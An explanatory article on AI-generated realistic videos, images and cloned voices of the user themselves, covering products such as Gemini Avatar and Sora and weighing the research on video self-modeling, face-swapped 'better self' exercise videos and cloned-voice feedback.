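# When an AI system should generate realistic synthetic depictions of its own user

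## What is a synthetic depiction of the user?

A self-depiction is a realistic synthetic picture, video or voice of a person that an AI system makes and shows to that same person. The system usually works from a selfie, a short voice sample and a typed description of a scene. In Android Authority's *I just used Gemini Avatar to make an AI clone of myself* (2026), the journalist Joe Maring describes making one with Gemini Avatar, a feature of Google's Gemini app. He spent a couple of minutes reading series of numbers aloud to his phone, looking straight into the camera and turning his head to each side. Then he typed a request for a video of himself in a T-shirt with the site's logo, hanging out with the Android figurines at Google's campus, and watched the result. He thought the face and voice were very close to his own. He could still tell that the clip was AI-generated, but he was not sure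 that his mother could.

The definition excludes cartoons of the user, which are not realistic, and ordinary photographs, which are not synthetic. Edited footage is harder to classify. If a coach films a swimmer and cuts out every bad stroke, each frame is real, but the swimmer never swam the faultless length that the video shows. Psychologists have worked with such footage for decades in video self-modeling, in which people learn a behaviour by watching edited video of themselves performing it successfully. Much of the evidence relevant to self-depictions therefore comes from videos made without AI.

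### From a selfie to a scene

Research papers describe the general method, though commercial products may differ in the details. The process starts with a video model that isn't specific to the user. Developers add random noise to a huge collection of captioned videos and train a network to remove it. The trained network can then start from pure noise and remove it in small steps until the result fits a written description. At this stage it can generate a video of a man on a beach, but it can't make him look like a particular person.

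To depict a particular man, the system needs a compact record of his face. A second network reduces the reference photo to a set of numbers that stay much the same when the light or haircut changes but differ from person to person. The system feeds those numbers into the video model along with the typed description, so that each cleaning step moves the picture towards both the scene and the face. *Slot-ID* (2026), a paper on keeping people recognisable in generated video, describes it as common practice to extract identity cues from one portrait and inject them into a ready-made model. Some methods extract two sets of cues. According to *FaithfulFaces* (2026), ConsisID captures the overall structure of a face and its local details separately. With either approach, the system generates the face as new pixels, lit and angled to suit the scene, rather than pasting it from the photo.

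A single portrait doesn't show how the person's face moves in a smile, so the model has to fill in the movement. According to *Slot-ID*, the face then often deforms or starts to look like someone else's. A short reference clip supplies some of the missing information. *FaithfulFaces* reports that both open and commercial tools still distort faces when the movement is complicated. Maring's clip of a man loitering among statues was an easy case, and a somersault would be harder. Both papers promote a remedy, so they may emphasize the problem.

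Voice synthesis works similarly. One network reduces a voice sample to numbers that describe how the person sounds, a speech generator uses those numbers to produce new speech in that voice, and a video model matches the mouth movements to the speech.

The model fills in whatever the references leave out, sometimes with uncomfortable accuracy. The neuroscientist and writer Tim Requarth interviewed people who had used Sora, an OpenAI app that put users into generated videos. One of them, the producer Elena Piech, told Requarth (2026) that she had asked for scenes in her apartment and got a room that was "65 percent there", with the television in the right place and the wall colours roughly right. She at first suspected that OpenAI had gone through her photos, but the likelier source was the background of the selfie video she had recorded at set-up.

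Face-swapping, an older technique, starts from a finished video of someone else and replaces only the identity, largely preserving the movement and surroundings, as *Beyond Ambiguous Visual Cues* (2026) describes. Early versions had to be retrained for every person. Later ones, such as SimSwap, work on faces the model has never processed, according to *Why Fake?* (2026). A third technique, face reenactment, keeps the user's face and takes the expressions and head movements from another person's video.

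The difference between face-swapped and fully generated video matters when the video is supposed to show the user doing something well. A face-swapped dive shows a movement that someone actually performed, though the body is not the user's. In a fully generated dive, the model produces the movement to satisfy the prompt, and no one has performed it. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) acknowledges that earlier video models were "overoptimistic" and that when a basketball player missed a shot, the ball might jump to the hoop anyway. It reports that in the new model the ball would bounce off the backboard. That is an improvement, but a plausible bounce doesn't show that the player's technique is correct, and a learner who copies a generated free throw can't be sure that anyone could throw that way.

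### Kinds of self-depiction

Surveys of deepfakes sort them by technique. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (2026) lists face-swapping, the editing of facial attributes, reenactment and the synthesis of entire faces from noise. Maring's video fits none of these neatly because it places an existing person in a wholly new scene. To understand the effects on a user, it is more helpful to sort depictions by what the user sees on the screen.

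| Kind | What the user meets | What the system makes up |
|---|---|---|
| Retouched photo | A real photograph of themselves with different skin, hair, age or build | The altered features |
| New still | A photograph of themselves that nobody took | The whole picture, apart from the likeness |
| Video avatar | Themselves moving and talking in a scene | The movement, the setting and often the words |
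| Cloned voice | Their own voice speaking words they never spoke | The performance, and sometimes the script |
| Talking future self | An older version of themselves that answers questions | The ageing, and the life it describes |
| Virtual double | A figure with their looks that acts independently of them | Its behaviour |

The word "avatar" has different meanings in research and in consumer products. In virtual reality research, it normally means a body that the user controls from moment to moment. If a computer controls a figure that looks like the user, researchers call the figure a virtual double, or doppelganger. Google's *Create, use & manage your avatar* defines an avatar as a digital version of the user made from selfie and voice recordings. The user types a prompt and then watches the result, so Google's avatar is closer to a double, and findings about bodies that users control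 may not apply to it.

One depiction can combine several kinds. A talking version of the user's future self, for example, might use a retouched photo, a cloned voice and a language model that supplies the answers. The retouched photo is the most modest of the six kinds and the easiest to overlook, because the rest of the image is real.

### Requester, subject and audience

A deepfake usually means realistic synthetic media that shows a real person doing or saying something they never did or said. Normally one person makes it, another appears in it, and third parties watch it. The standard objection is that the subject never agreed. Maring was the requester, the subject and the first viewer of his video, and he agreed to it by asking for it. Consent is much easier to obtain here than when the subject is, say, a politician or a former partner.

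The video may still be harmful. The standard worry about the audience of a deepfake is false belief, as when voters think that a politician really gave the speech. Someone who typed the scene a minute ago believes nothing false about it, but seeing themselves in it can affect them even though they know it is synthetic. It might teach them a skill, change how they feel about their body, or make a product more tempting. Some Sora users told Requarth that they had faint memories of things they had only watched themselves do. One of them, Andrew Deutsch, who works in animation, coined the word "propagandi" for propaganda that a person directs at themselves. The effects on the viewer are therefore the main concern, whereas with an ordinary deepfake they are one of several.

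The requester, subject and audience can easily be different people. A user who sends colleagues a video message from a synthetic likeness of themselves is still requester and subject, but the audience is now the colleagues, who may not know that the video is synthetic. Sora also separated requester from subject by allowing users to let others generate their likeness. MacRumors' *OpenAI Discontinuing Sora AI Video App* (2026) notes that this permission could extend to anyone on the app. Deutsch used Sora to make a video of himself and Piech jet-skiing on New York's East River. He had requested this depiction of himself, while Piech had given only a general permission and then watched herself in a scene she had not chosen.

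An unsolicited depiction is one the system makes on its own initiative. The user is both subject and audience but has not requested it, so one cannot simply argue that they consented, and it still affects them in all the ways a requested depiction would. Current avatar products mostly avoid this by waiting for a prompt. YouTube comes slightly closer to it by offering a button labelled "Add me to this scene" on some short videos. The user still has to press the button, but somebody else devised the scene and the platform made the suggestion.

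All of this assumes that the face belongs to the person at the keyboard. That is one reason for the spoken numbers and head turns, which serve as a liveness check (a test that a real person is in front of the camera).

### Past, possible, ideal or impossible

Self-depictions also differ in how the scene relates to the user's life. The scene can show the past, accurately or with changes. It can show something possible, such as the user giving next week's presentation, or an ideal, such as the user ten kilos lighter or fluent in Japanese. It can also show something impossible, and the sample prompts in the companies' help pages tend towards this kind of fantasy. Google's *Create and use an avatar in Gemini Apps* suggests the user facing a dragon, and YouTube suggests the user flying above the clouds.

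The dragon is probably at the safe end of the range, since nobody will mistake it for a record or take it as a standard to live up to. Google also promotes much plainer uses. In *Create, edit and star in videos with two Google Vids updates*, Luk (2026) recommends a personal avatar to people who want to send a quick video update but are not camera-ready. Such a clip is both possible and mildly ideal, because it shows the user doing something they could easily have done that morning, but looking a little better than they did. Unlike the dragon, it resembles an ordinary recording.

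A system often cannot tell what a scene means to the user without knowing something about them beyond the prompt. "Show me finishing a marathon" is a souvenir for someone who ran one last year and a goal for someone in training. For someone who has lost the use of their legs, it could be comforting or cruel.

### What people can use now

Tools that make a person's likeness speak from a script have existed for a few years. In July 2024 a journalist at GZERO Media (2024) used Synthesia, a tool from a British startup, to make a virtual version of himself that spoke whatever he typed. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2025), ChatGPT's image generator, which makes still pictures, attracted 100 million new users in the week after its launch in March 2025. He attributes its success to people's love of personalised images of themselves, their friends and their family.

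OpenAI took the same idea to video with the Sora app on 30 September 2025, at first by invitation in the United States and Canada. After making one short recording, users could put themselves into any scene through a feature OpenAI called characters and many people knew as cameos. The app passed a million downloads in five days according to Requarth, or in about a week and a half according to MacRumors. Interest then faded, which MacRumors attributes partly to OpenAI's restrictions on videos of celebrities. On 24 March 2026 the company announced that it would close the app. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) cites the computing power Sora used at a time when every leading AI company was short of it. The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives 24 September 2026 as the end date for the API, which let other companies'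 software use the model.

By then Google had a successor on the market. *Introducing Gemini Omni* (May 2026) presented a model that turns any mix of text, images, video and voice samples into a video, and that included a feature called Avatar. Google held back general speech editing in videos for further testing, so at first Avatar was the only way to put new words into a real voice. In June the company opened the feature widely to paying subscribers aged 18 or over. The reviewer in Android Authority's *Google's wild Gemini tool that creates a talking, moving AI clone* (2026) expected most acquaintances to be fooled. Unlike Sora, Google lets only the owner use an avatar. Every video carries an invisible watermark called SynthID. It is a provenance mark, which is a label, watermark or file record showing that AI made or changed a picture. The mark helps strangers who think to check, but the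 person who typed the prompt already knows that AI made the video.

On 16 July 2026, Google added personal avatars to Google Vids, a video editor aimed mainly at workplaces, for business customers and paying subscribers. Google limited them to English-speaking adults outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom (*Cast yourself in AI video clips using your personal avatar*, 2026). *Creating your own avatar in Google Vids just got a lot easier* (Mehta, 2026) reported on 3 November that Vids could now build an avatar from a single uploaded photo and a stock voice. The older method had required a scan of the face from several angles and a recording of the user's voice. *Google Vids now lets you create a personal avatar at no cost* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google announced personal avatars for free accounts in early November, put the plan on hold a day later without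 explanation, and went ahead on 17 November. Google ties a personal avatar to the account holder's own likeness, but the photo method requires no head turn or spoken numbers, and a user can upload someone else's photo as easily as their own.

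## Does watching yourself succeed improve performance?

Video self-modeling, or learning from edited footage of one's own successes, seems to help fairly often, but far more for some people and purposes than for others. The most dependable results come from footage of things the person really did. The technique dates from the early 1970s, according to *Video Self-Modeling Is an Effective Intervention for an Adult with Autism*. In *A review of self modeling and related interventions*, Dowrick (1999) counted about 150 published studies, with participants ranging from toddlers to grandparents.

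### How therapists make the videos

Suppose a six-year-old boy with autism hardly ever asks other children to play. *Feedforward and Self Modeling* (Dowrick, 1991) sets out the steps a therapist would follow. She first assesses the boy and breaks the task into parts, such as walking up to another child, looking at them and asking a question. Then she films him, either having him act out the behaviour or recording until he does it on his own. She cuts out the failed attempts, the long hesitations and the adult prompting him off camera, leaving a short clip in which he walks up to a girl and asks her to play. He watches the clip regularly and gets chances to try the same thing in real life, and the therapist counts how often he does.

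If the boy can already ask but rarely does, the video collects his best real examples, which Dowrick calls positive self-review. In feedforward, a term Dowrick coined, an editor combines smaller things the person can do into a video of something they have not yet achieved. A child learning a trampoline routine may be able to do each of the five moves but not all five in a row. A coach can film many attempts and join the best version of each move, so that the child appears to complete the routine. For a child who talks at home but never at school, a therapist can film the child answering a parent, film the teacher asking the same questions, and splice the two together so that the child appears to answer the teacher.

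Positive self-review makes a person's performance look better than it was by leaving out the failures. A feedforward video goes further by showing an event that never took place, though the editor still cuts it from real footage.

### Why it might work

The usual explanation draws on the psychologist Albert Bandura's work on self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can carry out a particular action. Bandura held that this belief comes most strongly from succeeding at something yourself and from watching someone else succeed. A self-modeling video offers a bit of both. He also argued that people pay more attention to a model who resembles them, and in a self-modeling video the model is the viewer.

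If this is right, confidence should rise and performance should follow. Confidence does tend to rise. *The impact of self-modeling on athletic performance and self-efficacy* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pooled six sports trials with 137 participants and found a moderate gain in self-efficacy compared with control groups. But getting better at something also gives people good reason to feel more confident, so a rise in both doesn't show which came first. In one experiment the paper cites, children at a trampoline camp learned one routine with a feedforward video and another from spoken instructions alone. They scored higher on the routine with the video but were no more confident about it. By contrast, *Learner-controlled self-observation is advantageous for motor skill acquisition* (Ste-Marie, Vertes and colleagues, 2013) found that self-efficacy helped to predict how well learners performed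 later, as did having control over when they watched themselves.

A rival explanation is that the video helps by providing information. A swimmer can't see her own elbow leave the water, and a good clip shows her where it should be and when. On this view, confidence is a by-product, and a clip of another competent swimmer might work just as well.

Dowrick came to prefer a third account, which he sets out in *Self model theory* (2012). It starts from the observation that people sometimes change their behaviour after watching themselves faster than ordinary practice can explain. He proposes that the viewer already has the component behaviours, and the video supplies a new arrangement of them that the viewer can call up when the occasion arises. He compares this with imagining one's own future and calls it "learning from the future". He also reverses the usual order, treating learning from oneself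 as the basic process and learning from other people as the substitute.

The three accounts imply different requirements for a synthetic video. If the improvement comes from confidence, the video has to persuade viewers that they could do the task. If it comes from information, the video has to show the movement correctly. If Dowrick is right, the viewer must already be able to perform each part of the movement, so a video of a beginner doing a triple somersault would teach the beginner very little, however convincing it looked.

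### Evidence from people with disabilities

Most of this research uses single-case designs, in which researchers measure one person repeatedly before and after treatment starts, so each person serves as their own comparison. *Video Self-Modeling for Individuals with Disabilities* (Mason, Davis and colleagues, 2016) pooled 14 such studies that met its quality criteria, using a statistic called the improvement rate difference.

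For example, a teacher might count how often a girl raises her hand in class on five days before she starts watching her video and on ten days after. Researchers then sort the days into improved and unimproved, drawing the line where it best separates the two periods. Nine of the ten later days count as improved, a rate of 0.9, and so does one of the five earlier days, a rate of 0.2. The score is the difference, 0.7. A score of 1 means every day with the video was better than every day without it, 0 means the video made no difference, and a negative score means things got worse. The score measures how reliably someone improved, not by how much, so a girl who went from one raised hand a day to two could score the same as a girl who went from one to twenty.

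Mason and colleagues found a strong average result of 0.73 across all 14 studies, but individual studies ranged widely, from −0.75 to 0.95.

| Comparison | Improvement rate difference |
|---|---|
| Kind of video | Positive self-review 0.88; feedforward 0.61 |
| Skill | Behaviour 0.88; independent living 0.84; social skills 0.76; academic work 0.25 |
| Participants | Autism 0.88; emotional and behavioural disabilities 0.81; intellectual disabilities 0.37 |
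| Delivery | Video alone 0.86; with planned rewards 0.70; as part of a package 0.58 |

The first row matters most for self-depictions, and it goes against Dowrick's 1999 suggestion that images of future success might be the most fruitful kind. But nobody randomly assigned participants to one kind of video or the other, and the two kinds usually have different purposes. With positive self-review, a boy tries to do more often what he can already do, whereas with feedforward he tries to do something new, which is harder by any method. So the gap doesn't show that feedforward would work less well than positive self-review on the same task. Often the two couldn't be used for the same task anyway, because there is no real success to film. A therapist can reasonably conclude that feedforward is a less reliable choice.

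The low figure for academic work is also open to dispute. Hertz (2019), in *The impact of video self-modeling on reading performance among struggling readers*, pooled 29 results from 11 papers in which children watched themselves reading with the mistakes edited out. Reading improved by 0.99 standard deviations, a large effect, though this can't be compared directly with an improvement rate difference, which measures something else. Hertz also found that the videos worked best alongside other help, while Mason and colleagues found that they worked best alone, so a reading teacher would draw different advice from the two analyses. Prater, Carter and colleagues (2012), in *Video Self-Modeling to Improve Academic Performance*, reviewed eight studies and called the method promising, which still seems about right.

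The evidence is strongest for young children with autism. Bellini and Akullian (2007), in *A Meta-Analysis of Video Modeling and Video Self-Modeling Interventions*, examined 23 single-case studies of autistic people aged 3 to 21 and concluded that the gains lasted and carried over to new people and places. But their analysis includes videos of other people as well as of the self, so it doesn't show that the gains came from watching oneself. The measured effect also depends on the statistic used. A doctoral dissertation, *Effects of Video Self-Modeling on Prosocial Behaviors among Children*, reports a large effect on one standard measure and a weaker one on a measure of how many treatment results lie outside the baseline range.

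### Evidence from sport

Sports researchers have run randomised trials, which give a better idea of what would have happened without the video. Wang and colleagues found ten such trials, with 244 healthy participants whose average age was about 17. Participants who watched self-modeling videos outperformed the control groups by 0.81 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the video group did better than about 79% of the control group.

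That is a large effect for watching video, and there are reasons to expect the true figure to be smaller. The confidence interval runs from 0.28 to 1.33, so the data are consistent with anything from a small benefit to a very large one. Results also varied considerably between trials. None of the trials combined concealing the group assignments in advance with keeping both participants and instructors unaware of them. Wang and colleagues found no clear sign that unsuccessful trials had gone unpublished, but concede that the usual tests for this are unreliable with so few studies.

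Their data do not establish their further claim that the improvement did not persist a week after the videos stopped. The five trials with a follow-up gave an average advantage of 0.59, with an interval from −0.09 to 1.27, which is compatible with the benefit disappearing and also with most of it surviving. Trials with more viewing sessions had larger effects, by roughly 0.15 standard deviations per extra session, but those trials also differed in other ways.

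Several individual studies found no benefit. In one that Wang and colleagues cite, a novice track cyclist's standing start improved no more with self-modeling than with ordinary spoken feedback. In *Effects of self-modeling on figure skating jump performance and psychological variables*, Law and Ste-Marie (2005) gave 12 teenage skaters a self-modeling video for one jump and none for another, and compared them with seven skaters who got no video. The videos didn't improve the skaters' jumps, confidence, motivation or anxiety, though with so few skaters the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The skaters still rated the videos very highly, so a user's enthusiasm for a self-depiction is poor evidence that it has taught them anything.

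### Is the self a better model than someone else?

A video of yourself succeeding is harder to make than a video of someone else who is competent, so it should work better to justify the effort. Direct comparisons of the two don't settle whether it does.

In three studies of autistic children and adolescents, videos of the learner worked as well as or better than videos of someone else. Sherer, Pierce and colleagues (2001), in *Enhancing conversation skills in children with autism via video technology*, taught five children aged 4 to 11 to answer conversational questions, using videos of the child for some questions and of another person for others. Both kinds of video worked equally well. In a later experiment by Marcus and Wilder, all three children learned to read letters from videos of themselves, but only one did so from videos of a peer, according to Behaviorist Book Club, a site that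 summarises behavioural research. Frolli, Ricci and colleagues (2020), in *Video Modeling and Social Skills Learning in ASD-HF*, compared two groups of autistic adolescents on everyday tasks such as dealing with a salesperson. The same site reports that those who watched themselves were faster and made fewer errors.

Results in sport are just as mixed. In *Does model type influence the effectiveness of combined action observation*, Chye, Chembila Valappil and colleagues (2025) list three earlier comparisons in which beginners learned more from watching themselves and two that found no difference. They also describe an experiment in which skilled golfers moved the putter better after watching themselves than after watching a skilled peer, but putted no more accurately. Wang and colleagues cite a recent trial with children learning front crawl that found no difference between watching an edited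 video of themselves, an unedited one, or a video of a peer.

Any advantage appears small in the pooled figures. *Moderating factors of video-modeling with other as model* (Mason, Ganz and colleagues, 2012) reported an improvement rate difference of 0.83 for autistic participants who watched somebody else, against the later figure of 0.88 for those who watched themselves. Videos shot from the performer's own viewpoint, which typically show a pair of hands and no face, scored 0.78 across a range of disabilities in *Efficacy of Point-of-View Video Modeling* (Mason, Davis and colleagues, 2013), slightly above the overall 0.73 for self-modeling. Different people took part in each set of studies, so small gaps mean little, but these figures give little reason to think that the learner's face is what makes the videos work. A good video of a stranger is a serious alternative, and one already exists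 for most common skills.

### Watching your own mistakes

The evidence suggests that watching an unedited recording of yourself helps less than watching an edited one. Clark and Ste-Marie (2007), in *The impact of self-as-a-model interventions on children's self-regulation of learning*, randomly assigned 33 children to one of three groups before swimming practice. One group watched edited videos of themselves at their best, another watched themselves swimming at their current level, and the third just practised. The children who saw the edited videos swam better afterwards and were more motivated and satisfied. Those who saw their ordinary swimming did no better than those who saw no video. Both video groups watched themselves, so the editing seems to have made the difference.

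Watching yourself do something badly may set you back. Chye and colleagues taught 28 beginners a wrestling move in which the attacker pulls the opponent off balance and grabs an ankle. Everyone practised the move physically. Some also imagined performing it while watching a stick-like figure that reproduced either their own movements or those of a skilled wrestler. After a week, the groups did not differ on any of 12 measurements of technique. But the researchers also tested how participants mentally organised the steps of the move. This organisation moved closer to the reference pattern in the control group and in those who had watched the expert, but further from it in those who had watched themselves. One such result among many null ones could be due to chance, though it is what one would expect if people learn whatever they watch, including mistakes.

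Showing people their errors can still be useful if someone helps them make sense of what they see. Trainers of teachers and doctors have long reviewed unedited recordings with their trainees, usually with a checklist of specific skills to look for, but a person alone with a phone has no trainer or checklist.

Videos edited to show success can also backfire. *Mental imagery and performance*, a review of research on gymnasts, describes an experiment in which 18 gymnasts competed on the uneven bars with and without feedforward videos. Overall, the videos made no difference, but gymnasts who were poor at picturing things mentally did worse with the video early in the season and better with it late. The researchers found this only after splitting a small group in two, so it may not hold up. If it does, showing people their edited success before they can use it may hurt their performance.

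Depression is a harder case. Dowrick lists it among the problems that therapists have treated successfully with self-modeling, but in his method a therapist selects the footage and the patient sees only adaptive behaviour. Those successes don't show that ordinary video would help. A depressed man who watches himself sit silently through a family dinner may take it as proof of what he already believed about himself. An idealised version might not cheer him up either, if he notices how different he is from the cheerful man on the screen.

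### From edited footage to generated footage

The better-supported kind of self-modeling depends on the person having done what the video shows, which isn't the case with a generated video. The boy who watches himself ask a girl to play is seeing evidence that he can do it. A woman who watches a generated video of herself giving a confident speech may find it encouraging or learn a useful gesture, but she would be mistaken to take it as proof of her own ability.

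Nearly all generated self-depictions of success are feedforward, but of a looser kind than Dowrick's. He built his videos from component behaviours that the person could manage, which kept the goal within reach. A video model has no such limit and can show a beginner performing at Olympic level as easily as slightly better than last week. The figure of 0.61 for feedforward therefore can't be assumed to apply to generated video, because it comes from clips made from the viewer's own movements.

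A small experiment described by Chye and colleagues suggests that it matters how far the video is ahead of the learner's current ability. People learned to rotate balls in one hand while watching recordings of their own attempts at normal speed, 1.5 times normal speed or 2.5 times normal speed. Only the group that watched at 1.5 times normal speed improved more than the controls. Speeding up a recording is a crude form of feedforward, but the experimenters knew exactly how far ahead of the learner the video was, whereas someone who asks an AI system for a video of themselves juggling doesn't know this.

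AI could also help with the older and better-tested method, which uses real footage of the learner. Editing has always been the main practical drawback of self-modeling, which is why Mason, Ganz and colleagues considered videos of other people more practical. Software that could search an hour of phone footage for a learner's ten best seconds and remove the coach's voice would make positive self-review much easier without fabricating anything. That only works for people who have managed the skill at least occasionally. Everyone else has to choose between watching somebody competent and watching a synthetic version of themselves, perhaps with their face swapped onto an expert's body.

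## Do AI-made versions of a better or older self work?

People exercise harder after watching their own face on a fitter body, and in one experiment the difference remained after four weeks. The evidence for cloned voices and for conversations with an older self is weaker. In most of these studies, it is also hard to tell how much the user's own likeness contributed, because it was combined with something else that might have helped, such as a good demonstration or an encouraging message.

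### Your face on a better performer

Ordinary feedforward takes a lot of footage and patient editing. Clarke, Xu and colleagues (2023) avoided this in *FakeForward* by taking videos of people who were better at the task and replacing their faces with the learner's. Learners see themselves succeed, using movements that a real person made.

A team led by University of Bath researchers first tested videos of a better self with exercise. According to the university, participants attempted six exercises, including planks, squats and press-ups. They tried each one once after watching a model demonstrate it and once after watching a video that put their own face on a model's body. The researchers chose models who resembled the participant and performed better, but at a level the participant could hope to reach. Participants did more repetitions, or held the position for longer, after watching the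 video with their own face, whichever video came first.

This is a better comparison than in most of the older research, because both videos show a competent performance by a similar body. If self-modeling worked only by giving people information about the movement, swapping the face should have made no difference. But participants could tell which video had their face in it, and the number of press-ups people do depends partly on how hard they try. A participant who guessed what the researchers were hoping for might have tried harder and done two more. People don't get stronger in the minute after watching a video, so the immediate gains must come from effort or technique, and they don't show that anyone would end up fitter.

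The second test put participants' faces on a proficient public speaker. Participants then felt more confident and thought they were more competent. The university says this improved people's speaking skills, but Clarke and colleagues claim only that it increased confidence and perceived competence. Nervous speakers may well welcome these effects, but they don't guarantee a better speech.

Zheng, Chen and Huang (2023), in *Learning Through AI-Clones*, came closer to measuring the speech itself. They had 44 international students practise online presentations in English, with either a recording of themselves or an AI-made clone. The clone had the student's face and voice but fewer repetitions and filler words, and better pronunciation. Using software to score the presentations, they found immediate gains only in the clone group. That is encouraging, but a gain found in only one group doesn't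 establish that the groups differed. The comparison was also an easy one, because the students' own recordings included their mistakes, and unedited video hadn't helped the young swimmers described earlier either. Comparing the clone with a polished video of another student would have been a harder test.

Another experiment kept the likeness constant and varied the skill. Frank et al. (2022) scanned each participant in three dimensions and built a virtual figure that either repeated the participant's own earlier squats or performed skilled ones. Participants watched the figure while imagining how the movement would feel. Those who saw the skilled version squatted better afterwards. Self-efficacy rose in both groups, even among people who watched themselves squat like a novice, so greater confidence can't explain the difference in performance. The quality of the movement shown seems to matter,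 which is a point in favour of face-swapping over fully generated video.

### Four weeks with a fitter self

An effect that lasts a few minutes is of limited use to someone trying to get fit. He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, adapted the *FakeForward* method and followed people for longer. The researchers filmed six performers, three women and three men, each with a different "ideal" body type. Participants sent in a headshot and chose the body they wanted, and software put their face on that performer. They watched a 30- to 40-second clip of the result before each exercise.

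Participants did two exercises to exhaustion each day. In the wall-sit, they leaned against a wall and held their hips and knees at right angles. In the crunch, they lay on their back and repeatedly raised their torso. He and colleagues scored everyone by percentage improvement over their own first day, so a woman who went from 40 crunches to 50 had improved by 25%.

The first experiment lasted a week and involved 28 people. Nine watched the videos, ten heard a motivational message in a clone of their own voice, and nine got neutral spoken instructions. The second lasted four weeks, dropped the voice messages and started with 31 people, who exercised at home and sent in daily recordings as proof. The table shows how many percentage points more each group had improved than the comparison group by the end.

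| Exercise | Video, one week | Cloned voice, one week | Video, four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-sit | 31 ahead (could be chance) | 47 behind (could be chance) | 31 ahead |
| Crunch | 62 ahead | 24 ahead (could be chance) | 28 ahead |

For someone who started at 40 crunches, a lead of 28 points is about 11 extra crunches, which is a lot for half a minute of video a day. But the estimates are rough. Based on the standard errors, the true lead after four weeks could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 56 points for wall-sits and from 12 to 44 for crunches. Practice alone also helped a great deal, as the comparison group's wall-sit times in the first experiment rose by roughly 13 points a day.

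The estimated lead on wall-sits was 31 points after both one week and four, so the first column doesn't show that the videos worked only for crunches. Scores in the first experiment varied so much that a lead of that size could have arisen by luck, but the longer experiment supplied enough data to make that unlikely. The lead on crunches shrank by more than half, as striking results from small experiments often do when researchers collect more data. The second experiment was not an independent check on the first, because 18 of its 31 participants had also taken part in the first.

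### How the effect wears off

For about the first two weeks, the video group improved faster than the comparison group. Its improvement then slowed, and in the final week the two groups improved at about the same pace, so the video group kept its lead.

Participants' feelings changed sooner than their scores. In the video group, enjoyment and the sense of being good at the exercises peaked around days five to seven, then fell back towards the level of the comparison group. Psychologists call this weakening response to repeated exposure habituation. Each participant in the longer experiment had only two clips per exercise, and one participant said he lost interest because the videos were so repetitive.

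He and colleagues think something more lasting replaced the novelty as participants came to treat the figure in the video as their own standard and no longer needed the excitement of seeing it. Consistent with this account, participants' wish to be like the figure tended to rise over the month, as did their confidence about exercising, apart from a slight dip in the last week.

A simpler explanation is that people who push themselves harder for two weeks get stronger, and stronger people stay ahead as long as both groups keep training. The researchers could have distinguished between the two explanations by taking the videos away from some participants halfway through, but they kept showing the videos to everyone in the group. If the simpler explanation is right, a user might need the video for only two weeks.

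The number of active participants also fell from 31 to 15, although another count in the paper has 17 finishing. In the comparison group, those who finished had enjoyed the exercises more from the start than those who left, while the video group showed no such pattern. The researchers argue that the video group was therefore compared with unusually keen participants, which made it harder for the videos to show a benefit. That's reasonable, but with fewer than ten people left in each group, one or two who improved a lot could shift the averages considerably. Money may have kept some participants going, since they earned 20 dollars for each full week and several said the exercises weren't relevant to their goals.

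### Was it the face?

The design's main weakness is that the comparison group got instructions rather than a video of somebody else. Everyone watched a short demonstration at the start, but only the video group saw a fit person perform the exercise every day just before trying it. That alone might have motivated them, regardless of whose face was on the body. *FakeForward* did compare the user's face with another person's, but measured only immediate effects. Together, the two studies make it plausible, but do not show, that a user's own face still helps after a month.

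There are two smaller problems too. He and colleagues assigned people to groups according to their physical condition and don't mention randomising, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they wanted to get fit. That could have biased the results in either direction. They also took the baseline score on the first day, after the first viewing. This probably made later improvement look smaller than it was, because the viewing may have given people an immediate lift, as it did at Bath, and so raised the baseline.

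One participant's remarks in an interview after the study show how a fixed target can go wrong. In one respect the participant sounded like an ideal user, saying of the video that "this is a body that I can achieve through training". They had also roughly doubled their number of crunches, a success by any ordinary measure. But the performer in the video was still better, and the participant said that "the standard in the video still felt out of reach".

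He and colleagues suggest showing a near-future self who is only slightly ahead of the user and improves as the user does. This fits the ball-rotating experiment mentioned earlier, in which only the modest speed-up helped. Software could cheaply produce a new clip every week, which a human editor could not, but it would need to know how the user was really doing. Someone would also have to test whether a depicted self that keeps improving prevents the discouragement or only ensures that the user never catches up.

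The choice of body is more worrying. Participants picked an ideal physique and then watched a version of themselves with it every day for up to a month, but the researchers did not measure how participants felt about their actual bodies. They did ask whether participants wished they could be more like the figure on the screen, and agreement rose steadily. He and colleagues interpret this as growing aspiration, but growing dissatisfaction would produce the same answers. Seeing idealised bodies can harm some people, so a fitness app that copied this design should find out whether it increases aspiration or dissatisfaction.

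There is some evidence that a person's own likeness doesn't suit everyone. In the virtual reality experiment *self conversation with a sporting celebrity enhances later physical exercise*, 20 people had a virtual body that looked like them and another 20 had a generic one of the same sex. A week later, men given their own likeness had improved their exercise routines more than men given the generic body, while the reverse was true for women. The researchers think this is because women are more likely to be dissatisfied with their bodies. Splitting such small groups by sex leaves very few people in each, and the researchers call the study exploratory, but the result is still a reason not to make the user's own body the default.

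### Hearing a better self

A cloned voice is easier to make than a video, and no one has to decide what body to show. In He and colleagues' study, participants wrote down their goal for the day and five words describing their ideal self. A language model turned these into a few sentences of first-person encouragement, and a speech generator read them aloud in the participant's voice. Participants heard the message once before exercising.

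Many found hearing a clone of their own voice funny or distracting. One said that once you start exercising, you basically stop thinking about it. The task may be part of the problem, since a pep talk can't show anyone how to hold their back against a wall. The voice may also seem unfamiliar, because people rarely hear themselves as others do. When we speak, some of the sound reaches our ears through the skull, which makes our voice seem lower and warmer, so even an accurate clone can sound like somebody else.

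The method ought to work better for speaking a foreign language. *AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for practising English conversation. If a learner ordering coffee says "I want one hot latte... medium size", the system says "Can I have a medium hot latte?" in the learner's own cloned voice, and the conversation continues. Twenty South Korean adults tried this version, one that used a neutral synthetic voice, and one that listed their errors in writing.

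Learners found both spoken versions more emotionally engaging than the written corrections. On a six-point scale, the written version scored 4.03, the neutral voice 4.77 and the learner's own voice 4.83. The difference between the two voices could easily be chance. Learners seem to have liked hearing a better sentence without being told off. But when asked which version was the most motivating, 13 of the 20 picked their own voice. One said it made her goal seem within reach with a little more polish, and another described "a kind of unwarranted confidence".

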